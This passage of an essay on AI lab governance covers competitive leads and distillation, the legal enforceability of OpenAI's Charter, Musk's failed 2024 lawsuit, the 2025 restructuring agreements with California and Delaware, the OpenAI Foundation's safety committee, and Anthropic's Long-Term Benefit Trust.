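### How long does a lead last?

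A careful developer that is ahead of its competitors can use the extra time for testing, but only until they catch up. In 2019, more than five groups had copied GPT-2 within about six months of OpenAI's first announcement. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten estimated that the best closed models were about six months ahead of the best open ones, and had been for several years. These figures are rough, but Bostrom's imaginary developer also needed six months to build its controls.

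A leading company usually has less time than that, because its closest competitors are other companies with closed models. In the fall of 2026, first place on a major ranking changed hands within weeks. Secrecy doesn't guarantee a lead, since Anthropic and OpenAI separately found the weaknesses in cryptography they announced in December.

Rivals can also learn from a model without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Lawfare describes AI knowledge as "leaky" for reasons like this and argues that racing ahead often speeds up competitors instead of leaving them behind.

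In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. Accounts differ on how much this helped the companies. Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington saw it as the main reason the Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The US government was also tightening its controls on Chinese companies, so it had a reason to emphasize copying rather than Chinese research.

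Distillation puts the founding promises of broad access and safety in conflict, even when a developer keeps its weights secret. When more people can use a model, a rival can more easily collect its answers and train on them to catch up, which leaves the developer less time to be careful with the next model. Restricting access makes copying harder, but the public gets less use of the model, and nothing obliges the company to spend the extra time on safety.

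## Can anyone hold a developer to its charter?

State officials can hold OpenAI to some of its promises, but the public mostly can't, and the Charter's promises are among the hardest to enforce. The attorneys general of California and Delaware won new commitments on safety when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Musk sued as a donor to OpenAI and lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long, so the court never decided what the founding promises meant.

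### Who can sue over which promise

A public charter is a statement of policy. Critics can quote it and employees can appeal to it, but it has little legal force unless another document makes it binding.

A certificate of incorporation creates a corporation under state law and states its purpose. A charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to that purpose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes its beneficiaries as "all of humanity." Delaware's attorney general, who is elected by the state's voters, represents those beneficiaries in court.

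If the directors of a public benefit corporation neglect its public purpose, only shareholders can sue, and courts give the directors a lot of leeway.

| Kind of promise | OpenAI's example | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Public charter | The 2018 Charter | Nobody directly |
| For-profit company's certificate | Directors must put the mission first on safety | Shareholders |
| Charity's legal purpose | AGI should benefit all of humanity | The charity's directors and the attorney general |
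| Contract or trust with a donor | The terms Musk said came with his gifts | The donor, within a time limit |
| Agreement with a state | The 2025 agreement with California | The state's attorney general |

A private person can ask an attorney general for "relator status", which is permission to sue on the public's behalf. California refused Musk's request in 2025.

Even a certificate can change. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, says that by 2025 OpenAI's certificate stated the Charter's mission as the organization's purpose.

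### Musk's lawsuit

Musk's 2024 lawsuit accused OpenAI of abandoning openness and of betraying its nonprofit mission by working with Microsoft to make money from its technology.

Musk's case on openness was weak because OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation contained only a qualified promise to open-source technology, and he had agreed by email in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open.

Musk had better grounds on profit. OpenAI said in the same certificate that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person", and it "irrevocably dedicated" its property to its charitable purposes. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, kept telling the jury, "You can't steal a charity." The Daily Journal reported that Molo compared OpenAI's for-profit company to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos.

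OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations came with no conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). OpenAI had given California a fuller defense a year earlier, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). It said that when the nonprofit moved assets into its for-profit company in 2019, the nonprofit received a stake of equal value, based on an independent valuation.

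Molo's argument partly stands even if OpenAI's nonprofit got a fair price. A museum that sold all its paintings at fair prices would have plenty of money but could no longer function as a museum. The nonprofit exists to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, so its control over how the company builds and uses AGI matters more than the price it got.

The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise, because it ruled that Musk had sued too late. *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) reports that the nine jurors took two hours to find that he had missed the deadline. Their role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding the same day, May 18, and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

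Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, and no ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December. Fortune (2026) noted that he may struggle to win, because the timing was a question of fact and the judge saw substantial evidence for the jury's finding. If he won on timing, he would presumably still have to prove the rest of his case.

He called the verdict a technicality. Time limits on lawsuits make sense because nobody should have to defend a decision forever, but they suit a promise broken on a known date better than one loosened over ten years. A donor who notices the first small change has to sue before knowing how far the changes will go, or risk losing the right to sue.

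Musk was also poorly placed to represent the public. He owns a competing AI company, and The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a tactic to slow a rival. He testified that he left OpenAI after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and wouldn't give him a fair share of it. That makes it hard for him to argue that OpenAI's founding promises ruled out a for-profit. But the public's claim doesn't depend on Musk's motives, and the attorneys general could press it without him.

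### What OpenAI agreed with two states

Investors had pushed OpenAI to restructure. According to the Fletcher School, the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless the company became a more conventional business. That December, OpenAI proposed to let a public benefit corporation run the company while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

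The attorneys general intervened, and OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, would stay in control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged that the company had changed its plan after talks with the two states. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure with the proposal and the final deal.

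| | 2019 to 2025 | First proposal | Final deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the company | Nothing | Choice of directors; safety decisions |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the stop-and-assist clause apply? | Yes | Not by default | Yes, with the rest of the Charter |
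| What is the nonprofit's financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About 9–19% | 26%, plus a possible later grant of shares |

The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, which give the foundation's board the sole power to appoint directors and the power to remove them. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation keeps control only as long as it holds the special shares, and its board decides whether to give them up.

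The deal's strongest terms cover safety and security. On these issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not profit. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require precautions or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

But the agreement doesn't precisely define a "safety and security" issue. Releasing a dangerous model clearly qualifies, while lobbying against a safety law may not. Decisions about who gets a harmless model, what to charge for it, and whether to publish its weights probably don't qualify, so directors can still weigh those against profit. The states therefore gave OpenAI's promise of caution much more legal protection than its promise of broad access.

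The financial terms could also make the foundation less cautious. It will receive more shares if the company's stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed, even though its committee is supposed to decide when to slow down.

### Does the Charter count?

California's agreement requires the for-profit company, a public benefit corporation (PBC), to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Delaware's summary of its own terms goes slightly further by committing the company to use those principles. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions".

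Neither California's agreement nor Delaware's summary mentions the stop-and-assist clause by name. *Not For Private Gain* calls the Charter's inclusion important, but says the clause would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to legally bind the company, and it isn't there.

California's agreement lists six kinds of change that need the foundation's written approval and four that require 21 days' notice to the attorney general. Neither list includes changing the Charter, though both include changing the company's stated mission. The agreement refers to the Charter "as published at" OpenAI's web address. California could argue that this means the text of October 2025, while OpenAI could argue that it means whatever the page contains now. A court in San Francisco would hear that dispute.

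The agreement doesn't clearly require OpenAI to honor the clause. But if OpenAI did so by merging with a rival, the agreement might require it to get the foundation's approval and notify California first.

An attorney general could still use the clause as evidence of what OpenAI's mission means and ask why the foundation ignored it. But a court would be very unlikely to order OpenAI to stop competing based on a clause that doesn't define which rivals qualify or what help they would get. California would have a much simpler case if OpenAI deleted the Charter from its website.

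### The first year

The day after the restructuring, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the foundation's control "illusory" because nothing showed that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. Testimony at Musk's trial has since provided some evidence that it has. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said it had met no resistance.

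Not For Private Gain (2026), in its September review of OpenAI's compliance, found that OpenAI had met or probably met most of its commitments, but questioned whether the foundation could really supervise the company. The safety committee's members work part-time, and there was no public evidence that it had any staff of its own. The review also reports that Taylor, testifying at the trial, described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This description is odd because the foundation is supposed to check the company.

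The July break-in at Hugging Face was the hardest test so far. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27 but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings, so it is unclear whether the committee had a chance to halt the evaluation.

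In its review, the group also asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the stop-and-assist clause and to explain how it would carry out the clause. The group suggested that OpenAI do so in the annual mission report required by the agreements.

Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If they vote to remove a company director, they may be voting on themselves or a close colleague. When the critics published their review, Kolter was the only foundation director who wasn't on the company's board, and OpenAI had to add a second by late October.

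On September 9, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and former Anthropic trustee. That left nine of its 11 directors on both boards. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics in October, calls this the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a public-relations move after the Hugging Face incident. The suspicion is understandable, but OpenAI met the deadline several weeks early and chose someone with the safety expertise that Not For Private Gain had asked for, when a customer or investor would have been a much more comfortable choice. The main problem is that the nine directors who sit on both boards can still outvote the two who don't.

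The *OpenAI Report Card* also lists financial conflicts. Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held personal stakes in the chip company Cerebras. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the agreement with California. Taylor runs a company that partners with OpenAI. These ties make it harder to believe that directors will ignore money whenever safety is at stake, though they don't prove that anyone made a bad decision.

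OpenAI had answered similar criticism in its 2025 letter to California. It argued that the nonprofit had real control because it could appoint and remove directors, that most of the nonprofit's directors were independent, and that some of OpenAI's loudest critics, Musk above all, would profit if OpenAI failed. It also cited free use of ChatGPT worldwide as evidence that it was fulfilling its mission. The argument about control depends on whether the nonprofit's directors would use their power against a board made up mostly of themselves. The free use of ChatGPT is evidence of broad use, but it is little evidence of caution or control.

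California has relied on more than the agreement. Its attorney general's office investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and the Los Angeles Times reported that the state sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. A state can sue over such harm without proving what a founding promise meant, so ordinary law may be a better protection than the Charter.

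### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave some power over its board to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the same stated purpose as the company. According to *Amoral Drift*, the Trust's special class of shares would eventually let it elect three of Anthropic's five directors, and Anthropic raised enough money for this to happen by 2025 at the latest.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect one another, and by the time the chapter appeared, two had left without being replaced. Short terms may keep trustees from becoming too attached to the company, but the chapter expresses doubt that people who serve so briefly will feel responsible for it the way owners do.

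The trustees can elect directors who would stop a dangerous release, but the chapter doesn't describe any power for the trustees to stop one themselves, as OpenAI's safety committee can. However, because the trustees are a separate group, they have fewer divided loyalties than a foundation board whose members mostly also sit on the company's board.

The Trust is harder for outsiders to enforce. It has a purpose but no beneficiaries who could sue, and the agreement that governs it isn't public. Anthropic's legal advisers say the company can sue the trustees, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough. Stockholders have a reason to sue trustees who cost them money, but very little reason to sue them for allowing something profitable and unsafe, which the Trust exists to prevent.

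OpenAI's arrangement seems better on this point, because its nonprofit answers to two attorneys general. A combination of the two arrangements would be stronger than either. It would have trustees who don't sit on the company's board and can directly veto releases, and a public official who can sue if the trustees fail to use that veto.

Legal control might not be enough to hold a developer to its charter. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way market pressure leads companies to shed their social commitments. They were mainly concerned with shareholders. The Harvard chapter argues that AI companies face as much pressure from employees and suppliers who have a share in future profits as from shareholders. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman in 2023, but the staff had enough power to reverse the decision.

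In its 2025 letter, OpenAI called it "outrageous" to suggest that employees had acted only for the money, and the critics had no proof that they had. But whatever the employees' motive was, a trust or foundation that wants to stop a profitable product would need the support of people who would lose money if it did.

### May founders change their minds?

OpenAI argues that changed facts justify revising its promises. In its letter to California, it wrote that GPT-3 took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, which it had released two years earlier, and that donations could never have paid for such growth. By this argument, companies with no charitable mission would have overtaken OpenAI if it had kept its original form.

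This is a good reason to change how a developer keeps a promise. Few people would want a charity to fail because it refused to change how it raised money. OpenAI can fairly say that its founders cared about who benefits from AGI, and that relying on donations was just their first idea of how to pay for developing it.

But some means are also protections. In a court filing that supported Musk, a group of former OpenAI employees called nonprofit control a "fundamental safeguard" and said it was critical to attracting and keeping staff. OpenAI quotes them approvingly in its letter. If they are right, people took jobs at OpenAI partly because of that control, so OpenAI can't treat it as a detail of its financing. Not For Private Gain makes the related objection that OpenAI started its commercial company in 2019 to pay for its mission and then made commercial success a goal in itself.

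Competition is also a weaker excuse than the cost of computing, because OpenAI's founders knew from the beginning that companies would build AI for profit and set up a charity because they wanted something different. People often bind themselves in advance because they expect to be tempted later. A promise to put humanity before investors does little if it can be changed whenever large investments become available.

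Normally, someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it. A donor can agree to new terms, and an employee who dislikes them can at least leave. Humanity can't do either, so the attorneys general had to act on its behalf. They got much better terms than OpenAI first offered, but they also let OpenAI remove the profit caps and end the nonprofit's claim to govern AGI. Not For Private Gain called the second change "a poignant loss".

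Founders may revise a charter promise, but they shouldn't be the only ones to approve the change, especially when they or their investors gain from it. They should also announce the change promptly, so that people don't keep relying on the old version. OpenAI met part of that standard in 2025, when it published its plans and two states negotiated over them. It has done less for the stop-and-assist clause, which it left out of its 2026 principles without withdrawing it. If OpenAI no longer intends to honor the clause, it should say so and ask Kolter and Christiano, the two foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board, to approve the change.
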